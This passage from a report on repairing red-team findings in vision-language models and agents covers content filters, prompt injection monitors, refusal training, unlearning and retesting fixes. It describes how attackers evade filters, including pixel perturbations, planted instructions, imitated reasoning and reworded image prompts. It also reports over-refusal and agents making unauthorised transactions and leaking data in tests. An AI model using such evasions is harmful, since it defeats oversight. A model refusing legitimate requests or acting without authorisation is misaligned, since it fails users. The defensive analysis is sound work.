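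None of these classifiers can fix a misread scan. Llama Guard 3 Vision has a category for specialised medical advice, so it can flag an answer that contains a diagnosis, but it can't reliably check whether the model confused left and right.

### Monitors that reason about a policy

A reasoning monitor is a model that works through a written policy step by step before it gives a verdict. OpenAI uses one in ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5. Both products generate images and edit pictures that users upload, so OpenAI has to screen inputs as well as outputs.

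OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 describes two stages of filtering. Classifiers first check the user's request and refuse it if it breaks the rules. A monitor then checks all the text and images that go into the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

To test these safeguards, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce forbidden images. The generator produced 685 such images, according to an automated grader that judged each image ten times. The check on the request would have caught 77.2% of these, and the check on the finished image 87.3%. Together they would have caught 96.1%, leaving 27 that would have reached the user.

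In thinking mode, where the generator reasons before it draws, the two checks together caught only 87.5% of the forbidden images. The generator had already turned many harmful requests into harmless pictures, so forbidden images made up 6.7% of its output instead of 22%. The remaining forbidden images may have been harder to recognise. A drop in a filter's recall therefore doesn't always mean the product has become less safe.

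ChatGPT Images 2.5 added a check that considers an uploaded picture and the user's instruction together, to catch harmful edits. This could help when the two are harmless separately but harmful in combination. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that unsafe images got through for 1.09% of test prompts with one of the two Images 2.5 models and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. Neither difference from Images 2.0 was statistically significant. The image generators had also changed, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of the new check.

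OpenAI has not published a false alarm rate for either product, so these results don't show how often ordinary users have a harmless image blocked. The results also cover only images the products generated, so they are only indirect evidence of how well such a monitor would screen images uploaded to a vision-language model.

### Operator's prompt injection monitor

While the agent works, Operator's monitor checks the screen for planted instructions, which a content filter can miss. If it detects a suspected prompt injection, it pauses the task and warns the user.

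OpenAI tuned the monitor for high recall and tested it on 77 prompt injection attempts from red-teaming sessions. OpenAI reports 99% recall and 90% precision. The monitor missed one attempt, a borderline case that did not fool the agent. In a separate test, it flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, a false alarm rate of 0.34%.

After testers found new attacks in one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in one day. It has not described the attacks or the changes it made.

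| | Before the update | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 79% | 99% |
| Precision | Not reported | 90% |

*OpenAI*, a case study by the security consultancy ControlPlane, presents the rise in recall from 79% to 99% as an improvement on the set of 77 attacks. A ControlPlane employee took part in the testing, but the case study cites the system card as its source. The system card confirms both figures but doesn't connect the 79% with that set, so the earlier figure could come from a different group of attacks. Without a precision figure from before the update, we also can't tell whether the monitor caught more attacks partly by raising more false alarms.

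The 99% figure is also uncertain. With one miss in 77 attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%, and it could be higher for kinds of attack that nobody had tried. OpenAI doesn't say whether the test included attacks it had used for the update.

Even so, the case is good evidence that red teaming can lead to a fast repair. The monitor also caught an attack that the agent's training had not stopped. The final model was still susceptible to 23% of 31 test scenarios that had worked against earlier versions. Staff reviewed these successful attacks and considered only one truly concerning, which the monitor detected.

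A false alarm rate of 0.34% per screen can still be noticeable, because an agent looks at many screens during a task. If a task takes 50 screens and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause is

$$1-(1-0.0034)^{50} \approx 16\%.$$

The errors probably cluster on certain websites, so some users would see many more pauses than others.

### Why most alarms can be false

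A filter's false alarms, like an automated grader's, can outnumber its real catches when harmful cases are rare. Suppose users upload a million images and 100 of them are attacks. A filter with 99% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1% catches 99 of the attacks, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless images. Only 99 of its roughly 1,099 alarms are real, so the filter's precision is about 9%.

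In general, if a share $\pi$ of the images are attacks, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

When attacks are this rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the last few points of recall. In the table, recall stays at 99% and only the false alarm rate changes.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
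|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.34% | 3,400 | 3% |
| 3% | 30,000 | 0.3% |

The third row uses the Operator monitor's false-alarm rate on harmless screens. The monitor's published precision of 90% comes from a test with a high proportion of attacks, and would be much lower if only one screen in 10,000 contained an attack. The last row uses the false-alarm rate that Singh and colleagues measured for NVIDIA's classifier on harmless images such as forms, charts and diagrams. Most of those false alarms came from scanned documents, which can look like private information. A product for reading invoices would probably have more false alarms than one for identifying plants.

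How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. A thousand unnecessary pauses among a million images may be acceptable if the user can dismiss each one with a click, but suspending a thousand innocent users' accounts would be unacceptable. Reviewing all 1,099 alarms at one minute each would take staff about 18 hours.

A developer can reduce the number of false alarms by sending only the flagged images to a slower, more accurate second check. If that check kept 95 of the 99 attacks and cleared 95% of the false alarms, about 50 false alarms would remain and about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. The gain would be smaller if both checks made mistakes on the same images.

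### Delay, cost and privacy

A filter on requests makes the user wait before the model starts to answer, though the wait can be short. Singh and colleagues measured 76 milliseconds for NVIDIA's classifier on a request with an image, and 118 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4. Classifiers that use reasoning take much longer. Na built one that classifies in one step and found it about 150 times as fast as a reasoning classifier.

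The evidence that reasoning makes filters more accurate is mixed. Na's one-step classifier did slightly better on answers (an F1 of 77.3 compared with 76.6), while the reasoning classifier did better on requests (78.7 compared with 75.9), mainly because of the requests with images. Na suspects that this difference comes from how well each classifier processes images, not from the reasoning, but the experiment doesn't settle this. Singh and colleagues found that switching on reasoning did not consistently improve their classifier. As a compromise, *SingGuard* (2026) describes a filter with a fast mode for routine cases, where long reasoning often adds little.

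Checking answers adds a difficulty, because chat products usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the model has finished, so a developer has to either hold back the whole answer or accept that the user may read something harmful before the filter flags it. Na's classifier is fast enough to check the answer after each sentence and stop it partway.

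Each check also uses computing power, and a product that checks the request, the image and the answer may run several models for one reply. OpenAI offers its moderation model free, with usage limits, but it plans to keep updating the model, so developers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust them after each update.

Filters raise privacy concerns because they process everyone's pictures, including medical scans, identity documents and family photographs. A monitor for a browsing agent processes whatever is on the screen, which may include the user's email. People may also see some of this material. For Images 2.0, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for biological misuse, and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of it. OpenAI trained its public moderation model partly on real-world data, after removing identifying details. A hospital that can't send scans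 to another company could run an open-weight classifier on its own computers.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that releases a model's weights can recommend a filter, but users can leave it out. Llama Guard 4, for instance, is a separate download from the models it protects. Gong and colleagues make the same point about OCR filters on open models. To prevent a harm even when users control the software, the developer has to change the model itself.

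Publishing a filter's weights also helps attackers, who can then calculate which small changes to an image's pixels will make the filter label it safe, and test the result without alerting anyone. Chi and colleagues attacked Llama Guard 3 Vision this way, using 100 harmful conversations. Slight changes to the image raised the share of harmful requests that the filter labelled safe from 21% to 70%. When the filter checked the answers as well, similar changes raised the share from 6% to only 22%, because it relied mainly on the words of the answer. They therefore recommend checking both requests and answers.

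## Fixing a finding by retraining the model

A fix made by retraining works even without the developer's filters, but its effects are hard to predict because the model may learn something different from the training examples than the developer intended.

### GPT-4V's two sets of examples

OpenAI added two sets of examples with images to GPT-4V's post-training. One taught the model to refuse requests for help with illegal acts, and the other taught it to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences about people. The company concentrated on requests whose text and picture were harmless separately but could lead to harmful output together.

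The examples about illegal acts started as harmful typed requests that OpenAI already had. The company converted them in four steps:

1. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases in each request.
2. OpenAI replaced each phrase with a picture from the web.
3. People reviewed the results and removed those that no longer had the same meaning.
4. OpenAI combined the requests with various system messages (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), so that the refusal would hold up under different instructions.

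The human review matters because a picture can be ambiguous. If a photograph of a knife makes a threat look like a cooking question, training the model to refuse that prompt would teach it to refuse harmless requests too.

For judgements about people, OpenAI used examples that came directly from red teaming. In one, the user uploads a photograph of a person and asks what personality type that person has. The desired answer is a one-sentence refusal. Staff reviewed these examples too before training on them.

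| Result | Illegal acts | Judgements about people |
|---|---|---|
| Refused after training | 97.2% | 100% |
| Refused in the correct style, before | 44.4% | 7.5% |
| Refused in the correct style, after | 72.2% | 50% |

A refusal had the correct style if it was concise. OpenAI doesn't give the refusal rates before training, so the first row doesn't show how much the training helped. OpenAI also doesn't say how many requests each test contained. All three percentages for illegal acts match whole numbers out of 36, and those for judgements about people match whole numbers out of 40. The tests may have been that small, although larger ones could produce the same percentages. A model with a true failure rate of about 7% could still get a perfect score on 40 requests.

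OpenAI used refusals to fix only some of the testers' findings. It trained the model to refuse some, but not all, obviously harmful requests about hate groups. Refusal training can't teach a model to read a scan correctly.

### The cost of refusing broadly

OpenAI also made GPT-4V refuse to identify people, to judge whether two photographs show the same person, and to state someone's age or race in most cases. These refusals affect the blind users who wanted descriptions of faces, as well as people with ordinary tasks such as sorting old family photographs. OpenAI described its refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect".

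The GPT-4V card gives no over-refusal rate, so readers can't tell how many harmless questions the retrained model refused. The style score counted only short refusals as correct, so a longer reply that explained what the model could describe instead would have counted as a failure. OpenAI's newer tests count any safe answer as a success, so such a reply can pass.

A refusal is often the wrong response when the picture is harmful but the request is not, as when a content moderator asks for a summary of an extremist poster. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) is a benchmark for such cases. The models tested tended either to refuse outright or to produce dangerous content, when a careful answer could have avoided both.

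### Whether training on text carries over to images

Examples with images take more work to collect and longer to train on than text-only examples. Developers could save a lot of effort if training on text alone made a model safer with images.

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested this on two small open-weight LLaVA models. They used unlearning, which trains a model away from unwanted answers. Their method minimises

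$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{harm}} + L_{\text{refuse}} + L_{\text{normal}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the model's error in predicting harmful answers, and the minus sign means training increases this error, making those answers less likely. $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is the model's error in producing a refusal to the same requests. $L_{\text{normal}}$ measures how far its answers to ordinary questions have moved from the original model's. Refusal training, by contrast, only teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer others normally.

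The researchers changed only the language model and left the vision encoder and connector as they were. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 on two collections of attacks that use images. The researchers used the Llama Guard classifier to label answers as unsafe.

| Training | Attack success, Jailbreak in Pieces | Attack success, miniJailBreakV | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | None |
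| Unlearning on typed requests | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning on FigStep images | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
| Refusal training on FigStep images | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 hours |
| Refusal training on varied image attacks | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

Unlearning on text requests worked well against attacks with images and took about a sixth of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed at about 68%, but an automatic estimate of how much people would like the model's text answers fell from 0.49 to 0.31.

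The experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that training on images adds no benefit, because the typed requests covered many kinds of harm, whereas FigStep contains only one style of attack. Refusal training on varied image attacks lowered success rates almost as much as unlearning on typed requests did. The researchers did not try unlearning on that varied set, so they could not separate the effect of images from the effect of variety. The table better supports their other conclusion, that covering more kinds of harm matters more than including images.

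Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, repeated the experiment on three open models that connect images to the language model in different ways. Unlearning on typed requests again worked against FigStep images, reducing their success rate to below 5%. But when the researchers showed the models images of text in 11 styles, including role play and other languages, the models failed to refuse between 58% and 69% of the requests.

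The researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase, so some of those answers were harmless nonsense. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 16% to 39% of the answers as unsafe, but when people checked its labels on retrained models, they found it had missed 74% of the unsafe answers. The true attack success rate probably lies between the two counts. Either way, a developer that tested the fix only on FigStep would have thought it nearly complete.

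To improve the transfer, Balaji and colleagues retrained only the parts of the language model that most affected its response to the other kind of input. Llama Guard 4 then flagged none of the answers to the text images, but LLaVA still failed to refuse 47% of them. The researchers reported whichever setting scored best for each model on this test, so the results would probably be worse on new images.

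Training on images carried over less well to typed requests. After unlearning on image attacks, LLaVA still answered 14% of typed requests on the same subjects in ways that Llama Guard 4 flagged as unsafe. The other two models did so for 3% and 10%. Retraining only the vision encoder or the connector did not protect against typed requests. A developer that fixes an image finding with image examples therefore also has to retest typed requests.

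A model that refuses a harmful request in words may still comply when asked for a different form of answer. Some models can mark an object in a picture with a box or a point as well as describe it. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared five models, two of them closed, on harmful requests in both forms. On average, their refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for requests to locate something than for requests to answer in words. The researchers then trained two open models on refusals of harmful requests to locate something, mixed with harmless examples. This raised refusal rates by 64 to 85 points on requests from a subject area left out of training.

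### When a model learns the wrong cue

VLGuard, a 2024 dataset, pairs pictures with harmful and harmless questions and gives a refusal as the answer to each harmful one. SPA-VL, also from 2024, gives a preferred and a rejected answer to each question. Training on either dataset made models much more resistant to harmful requests and common jailbreaks, which suggested that refusal training was a simple and effective fix.

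*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that some of this success came from the wording of the questions. In VLGuard, one common question word opened more than 80% of the harmless questions, while "share" opened only harmful ones. A model could therefore do well in training by relying on a question's first word instead of its meaning.

To test this, the researchers reworded harmful questions to start with the common question word and harmless ones to start with "share". The table shows the LLaVA-1.5 results, with the score for the original wording first.

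| Training | Attack success | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% → 90% | 0.4% → 0.4% |
| Refusal training on VLGuard | 0.2% → 55% | 4% → 92% |
| Unlearning on VLGuard | 1.3% → 10% | 1.3% → 8% |

Attack success rose partly because the researchers tried three rewordings of each harmful question and counted a success if any worked. With a single rewording, attacks on the refusal-trained model succeeded 25% of the time. But rewordings that did not start with the common word remained ineffective, and hiding that word from the model made it much more likely to refuse. This is good evidence that the model had learned to rely on the word itself.

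The refusal-trained model also over-refused questions from another source, even when they were not reworded. It refused 4% of VLGuard's harmless questions but 69% of SPA-VL's, compared with 15% for the original model. A developer that took its harmless test questions from the training dataset would have missed most of this problem. A standard attack that adds an optimised string of characters succeeded only 5.5% of the time, so it would not have clearly exposed the weakness either.

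The unlearning method in the table makes the model's internal vectors for harmful requests resemble random ones instead of teaching it a set refusal. The retrained model was much less sensitive to the first word, and its accuracy on four tests of ordinary questions about images fell by no more than two percentage points. But 94% of its responses to harmful questions were irrelevant, and only 5% were refusals. It would therefore score well on safe completion and very badly on refusal rate, and a user who asked a harmful question innocently would get an off-topic answer with no explanation.

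These experiments used small models from 2023 and one public dataset, so they do not show that current commercial models depend on the same words. GPT-4V's training examples of illegal requests had pictures in place of words. The experiments suggest that if its harmless examples rarely did, the model could have learned to refuse any sentence written that way. Including harmless examples written the same way, such as a recipe question with a picture of an onion in place of the word, would guard against this. OpenAI does not say whether it included any.

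*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) also attributes both over-refusal and weakness against simple attacks to such shortcuts. It proposes training on threat-related images without labelling requests as safe or unsafe.

Newer models also respond to cues that have nothing to do with the request. *The Uncontrolled Variable* found that a blank image can make a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 percentage points more often with a black image than with a white one. Telling the models to ignore the blank image removed only a small part of the effect.

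Such a cue can offer some protection. Adding the blank image to requests for three commercial models reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 5 to 18 points, but it increased refusals of harmless ones by 23 to 51 points. Qwen3-VL 8B already complied with only 2% of the harmful requests, so it had almost no room to improve, yet the image increased its refusals of harmless requests by 29 points. The image had little effect on refusals in two earlier models from the same family. The newer model's training probably caused the change, but the researchers could not examine the training data to check whether safety examples were responsible.

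### Training agents to ignore planted instructions

For prompt injection, training has to teach an agent to ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's task rather than refuse.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent this kind of training before its release in July 2025. The agent's visual browser was better than the o3 version of Operator at resisting irrelevant instructions (95% against 89%), but worse at resisting attacks that tried to fetch and leak private data (67% against 75%).

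These scores are useful evidence about images because the visual browser works from screenshots. They don't show how much the training against injections helped, because the two products also differ in other ways and OpenAI gives no score for ChatGPT agent without that training.

OpenAI does not report the number of cases either. If each test had 100 independent cases, differences of six or eight points could arise by chance. The choice of scenarios may have affected the comparison too. If testers had found most of them by attacking one of the two products, the test would have been harder for that product.

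The agent's text browser scored 99.5% on a similar test. The 95% score on the visual test may be lower because its attacks were better. The visual test used scenarios from red teaming, while the text test used synthetic examples, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reading instructions from a picture.

### Automated attackers in training

Human testers can find new kinds of attack, but they can't write enough examples to train a model on. In December 2025, OpenAI described an AI attacker it had built to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker wrote a planted instruction, and a simulator showed it how the agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker then revised the instruction and tried again. OpenAI trained the agent on the kinds of attack it was currently failing to resist and gave all Atlas users the new version. The company published no attack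 success rates from before and after the training.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a more powerful successor. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack a varied group of models while training those models to resist. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded. The defending models earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they could not do well by just stopping work. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for the training of GPT-5.6.

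OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios it had not trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, and the human testers found one in 13%. OpenAI does not say how much time or how many attempts each had, so the comparison doesn't show which was better for the same effort.

An early version of GPT-Red found a new kind of attack that plants text imitating the target model's reasoning. Training reduced the attack's success rate from more than 95% on GPT-5.1 to less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

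OpenAI continued this training with GPT-6 Astra. In its internal tests of indirect prompt injection, where the instruction is in third-party content, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of about 18. The 3.77% matches the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

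That is a large improvement, but the attacks came from automated tests that OpenAI had developed with GPT-Red, so they may resemble the attacks Astra was trained on. The score is also an average over single attempts, whereas Gray Swan's figure of 8.5% is for attackers with 15 attempts. Astra's training also differed from GPT-5.6 Sol's in other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole gain.

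OpenAI says it checked whether the training had made its models less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests, and found that normal capabilities were unaffected. It gives no figures for over-refusal, so this claim is harder to assess than its figures on attacks.

### How much of this training concerns images

In OpenAI's examples, GPT-Red could control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a software tool. An agent with a visual browser might see any of these in a screenshot, but OpenAI does not mention image-based attacks in its description of GPT-Red. *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a reposted news summary, reports that OpenAI acknowledged it still needs people to find such attacks. This is a weak source, but consistent with OpenAI's own account.

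The results for Astra don't settle the question either. OpenAI does not break down the 99.79% score by whether the model read the instructions as text or saw them in a picture. Astra's separate tests of image input cover forbidden requests from users, not instructions from third parties.

Some of the resistance to planted instructions that Astra learned from text probably carries over to screenshots, as refusals of typed requests partly carried over to images in smaller models. But those refusals often failed when the text appeared in an unfamiliar style, and Astra's resistance could fail in the same way. OpenAI could test this by giving Astra the same planted instructions as page text and in screenshots with several styles of lettering.

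## Choosing between filtering and retraining, and testing the fix

Filters and retraining have different weaknesses, and a developer often ends up using both. The table compares them for a typical finding about images.

| | Filter around the model | Retraining the model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Sometimes within a day | Slower, because staff must collect examples, train the model and retest all of it |
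| Unseen variants | Misses what it can't read or recognise | May refuse new variants too, but often only some of them |
| False alarms | Blocks harmless requests, though staff can adjust the threshold | Refuses harmless requests, and staff have no simple setting to adjust |
| Running cost | Extra computing and delay on every request | Little or none after training |
| Side effects | Mostly limited to the requests it blocks | Can change answers on unrelated subjects |
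| Reversal | Switch it off | Train again, or return to an older checkpoint and lose its other improvements |
| Open weights | Users can leave it out | Comes with the model, though users can train it away |

The choice between filtering and retraining depends partly on what the model should have done. If it should have refused, as with a forbidden question written in an image, either fix can work. If it should have given a better answer, as with a misread scan, a filter can only block the request. Fixing prompt injection takes both, because a monitor can pause an agent, but the agent still has to learn to ignore the planted text and finish the user's task.

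Filters can miss a familiar kind of content when it appears in a new setting. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* found that classifiers misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of synthetic nude and sexual images that varied in context. Filters can also take a lot of computing power to run. OpenAI says it uses a significant amount to monitor GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the public version uses tools.

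For models that anyone can download, the last row of the table can matter more than all the others. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* describes a test of the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, ran the test and found that seven of the models complied with a plain request to undress the person in a photograph. The lead researcher said that developers could choose whether to add safeguards, and many had not.

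### Limiting or delaying a feature

A developer can also restrict the product by releasing a feature to a small group first, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2, holding it back until it passes a retest, or removing one of an agent's abilities. Unlike a filter, these limits don't depend on detecting an attack. For example, a planted instruction can't make an agent spend money if the product gives it no way to pay.

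A milder limit makes the agent ask before it acts. OpenAI does this with a confirmation policy, which consists of safety instructions added to the prompt that tell the agent when it needs the user's approval. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) classes such instructions as a separate kind of defence from filters and training. OpenAI tested four models with and without the policy in realistic workplace software, and the table shows results for two. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the rates are higher than in ordinary use.

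| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without → with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without → with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions. But Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, probably in large part because Astra was trained to be careful with consequential actions. The policy didn't reduce Astra's data leaks. The policy also works only if the model follows it, so removing an ability gives stronger protection.

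Limits affect everyone who uses the feature, including people who would never have run into the failure. Blind users, for example, lost descriptions of faces. If an agent asks for approval too often, people may start approving its requests without reading them. Limits are easiest to justify when the harm would be severe or hard to reverse and the developer has no other fix that works. The developer should decide in advance which test result would let it lift the limit, or a temporary restriction may stay in place because nobody has reviewed it.

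### Filter first, then training

Developers commonly add or update a filter first, as OpenAI did when it improved Operator's monitor in a day. They retrain the model once they have enough examples, and keep the filter as a second layer. The filter can catch some of the requests that the retrained model still answers, and developers can adjust it quickly when the next attack appears.

Filters also need updates after deployment. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small filter in a live product that went through six rounds of updates in response to new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmful content in the product's traffic. According to the paper, most public benchmarks stay fixed, so a filter can score well on them and still miss threats that appeared later.

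When a product combines a model with filters, good results for the whole product can hide a weak model. When OpenAI tested the Flare version of ChatGPT Images 2.5 on prompts meant to produce sexual images, its safeguards blocked 84.5% of them, and only 14.5% led to a safe image. For hate prompts, the safeguards blocked 10.1%, and 89.5% led to a safe image. The share of unsafe images that reached the user was about 1% or less in both categories, but a fault in the filters would matter far more for sexual content. Staff should therefore test the model with the filters off as well as on.

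### Why two layers can leave more failures than expected

In a hypothetical case, outside experts find that a model sometimes answers forbidden requests written in images. Staff build a test of 500 images, 400 with plain text and 100 with stylised text, such as poster lettering. They test the model without the filter, then the filter alone.

| | Plain text | Stylised text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
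| Test images | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Images on which the model fails | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of images the filter catches | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Expected failures with both layers | 1 | 24 | 25 |

The model fails on 10% of the images and the filter misses 20%. If the two kinds of error were independent, the product would fail on $500 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 10$ images. The correct expectation is 25, because the model and the filter both do badly on stylised text. To calculate it, staff have to treat each style separately:

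$$\text{expected failures} = \sum_g n_g\, m_g\,(1-r_g),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of images in style $g$, $m_g$ the share on which the model fails and $r_g$ the share the filter catches. For plain text this gives $400 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 1$, and for stylised text $100 \times 0.30 \times 0.80 = 24$.

Suppose the developer then retrains the model and cuts its failures on stylised text from 30 to 15. The filter still misses 80% of those, so 12 remain, plus the one from plain text, making 13. Without retraining, improving the filter so that it catches 60% of stylised text instead of 20% would also leave 13. Making the filter perfect on plain text would prevent only one failure, although it would raise the overall catch rate from 80% to 84%.

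Retraining reduces the failure rate across all 500 test images from 5% to 2.6%, but attackers won't keep to the test's mix of styles. An attacker who has learned to use stylised text would succeed 24% of the time before retraining and 12% afterwards.

Even these figures are based on the assumption that, within one style, the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's failures. If the filter missed every stylised image on which the original model failed, 30 of those failures would remain instead of 24. Finding the actual number requires running the complete product on all 500 images.

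### How to test the fix

Staff should first rerun the tester's original file and message on the same route and with the same settings. If the attack used to work one time in ten, staff need 29 safe answers in a row before the chance that an unchanged model would produce them falls below 5%. The original failure also needs to be clear. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairs that change a model's internal activity, includes only cases in which the model gave practical help with something clearly harmful. If the original answer was vague, staff can't easily tell whether the repair removed the problem.

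A fix that stops the original attack may not stop a close variant. According to MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a republished BBC report, the British security company Mindgard found a simple prompt that made ChatGPT produce such images. OpenAI added safeguards against that type of prompt, but Mindgard said that slightly reworded versions still worked. Tests of a fix for an image attack should vary the lettering, language, size and position of the text, and include some variants that nobody used in building the fix.

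Ordinary software has the same problem. *P2Patch* (2026) tested automated repairs of security flaws, tried to get around each repair that had passed its own check, and succeeded in 41 of 99 runs. A developer who checked only that the original attack was blocked would have accepted all 41 repairs. The rate doesn't carry over to AI models, but the experiment shows that blocking the original attack doesn't prove the flaw is fixed.

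Staff also need harmless images that closely resemble the attacks. For the invented finding, these could be concert posters in the same lettering, photographs of warning signs, and a screenshot of a threat from someone who wants to report it. A fix is most likely to cause refusals of harmless requests that resemble the attacks, and a general set of harmless questions could miss these refusals. Staff should run the same images on the old version to see which refusals are new.

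A new fix can undo an old one, particularly after retraining. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that Astra still resists them. A developer should keep the test cases from every finding it has fixed and run them on each new version, even when the latest change concerns a different subject.

All of these tests use attacks that staff have prepared in advance, whereas real attackers adapt to what they see. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. In earlier tests with fixed or weak attacks, most of these defences had reportedly stopped nearly every attempt. The last test of a fix should therefore be an adaptive attack by new outside testers.

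Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers which defences they face. That saves testing time, and the result doesn't depend on attackers staying ignorant of the fix. They also found that people can succeed where automated attacks fail. In a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 participants in a contest collectively succeeded in all of them. A handful of testers might do less well. The experiments used text, but a developer can apply the same method to images by letting testers redraw, resize or replace the picture after each answer.

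The original tester should try the fix too, because that person knows the finding best. New testers are less likely to stick to the same idea. Both need enough attempts to learn from the product's answers, and the developer should set that number beforehand. In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI used attackers that could change their approach over several messages, and passed the model only if it gave no unsafe help in any allowed attempt. This scoring suits a fix when an attacker would need only one success.

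### Why each new release needs retesting

A newer model can be easier to attack than the one it replaces. In October 2026, the AI security company White Circle reported this for image generators from Google and OpenAI. Its software searched for general strategies to get around the restrictions on nudity, then used each strategy to write several attacks. An attack counted as successful if at least one of three images broke the rules. EURweb gives the success rates.

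| Developer | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |

The rate more than doubled for both companies. OpenAI's newer model still did better than DALL-E 3, at 13.3%, so its safeguards had not steadily worsened. But GPT-Image-2.5-Flare was less safe against this attack than the version just before it.

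In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, Flare did slightly better. Unsafe sexual images reached the user for 4 of 193 prompts (2.07%) with Images 2.0 and 2 of 193 (1.04%) with Flare, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI notes that its findings apply to a fixed set of attacks. Both results could be correct, because a model can resist a familiar list of prompts slightly better and still be more vulnerable to an attacker who searches for new ones.

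The cause of the increase is uncertain. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports that White Circle thinks more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have given capability more attention than safety. Changes in the filters could also be responsible. White Circle tested the newer versions after completing its original study, so differences between the two rounds of testing may have contributed. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by attacking the old and new versions at the same time, with the same software and number of attempts.

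These products generate images, so the rates don't measure how often a vision-language model will follow text in a picture. Vision-language models need retesting too, for instance because a new version may read lettering that the old one could not. Staff should also retest when they update a filter, change its threshold or alter how the product shrinks images, even if the model stays the same.

### When to close a finding

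Before staff start on a fix, they should write down what result would count as success. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever improvement they get. A finding is ready to close when the developer has the following evidence for the version it will release:

- Staff reproduced the failure on the old version and measured how often it happened.
- The original attack and the new variants now succeed less often than the agreed limit, in each group of images as well as overall.
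- Refusals of harmless lookalikes have not risen above their own limit.
- Attacks from older findings still fail.
- New outside testers, who knew about the fix and could adapt, used their full number of attempts without finding an equally serious way around it.

The number of tests matters as well as the rate, since a small test can miss a common failure. A finding should stay open if testers are still getting around the fix when their attempts run out. *P2Patch* describes four runs in which new ways around the repair were still turning up in the fourth round, the last the researchers allowed.

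The invented finding would not be ready to close after retraining. The expected failure rate for plain text is 1 in 400, which may be acceptable, but 12 of the 100 stylised images would still get through. Staff could split the finding, close the plain-text part if outside testers agree, and leave the other part open and name someone responsible for it. If the developer decides to release the model anyway, it should record that it accepted the remaining risk and why. If staff marked the whole finding "fixed", the next team might not test stylised text.

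Developers also need a way to reopen closed findings. Mindgard had earlier shown that ChatGPT could produce nude images of real people by swapping in their faces. OpenAI said it had fixed this, but MyJoyOnline reports that the researchers then succeeded with a different method. A follow-up finding like this belongs with the original one, because it suggests that the fix blocked one method but left the model able to produce the images.

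### What to tell the tester, other developers and the public

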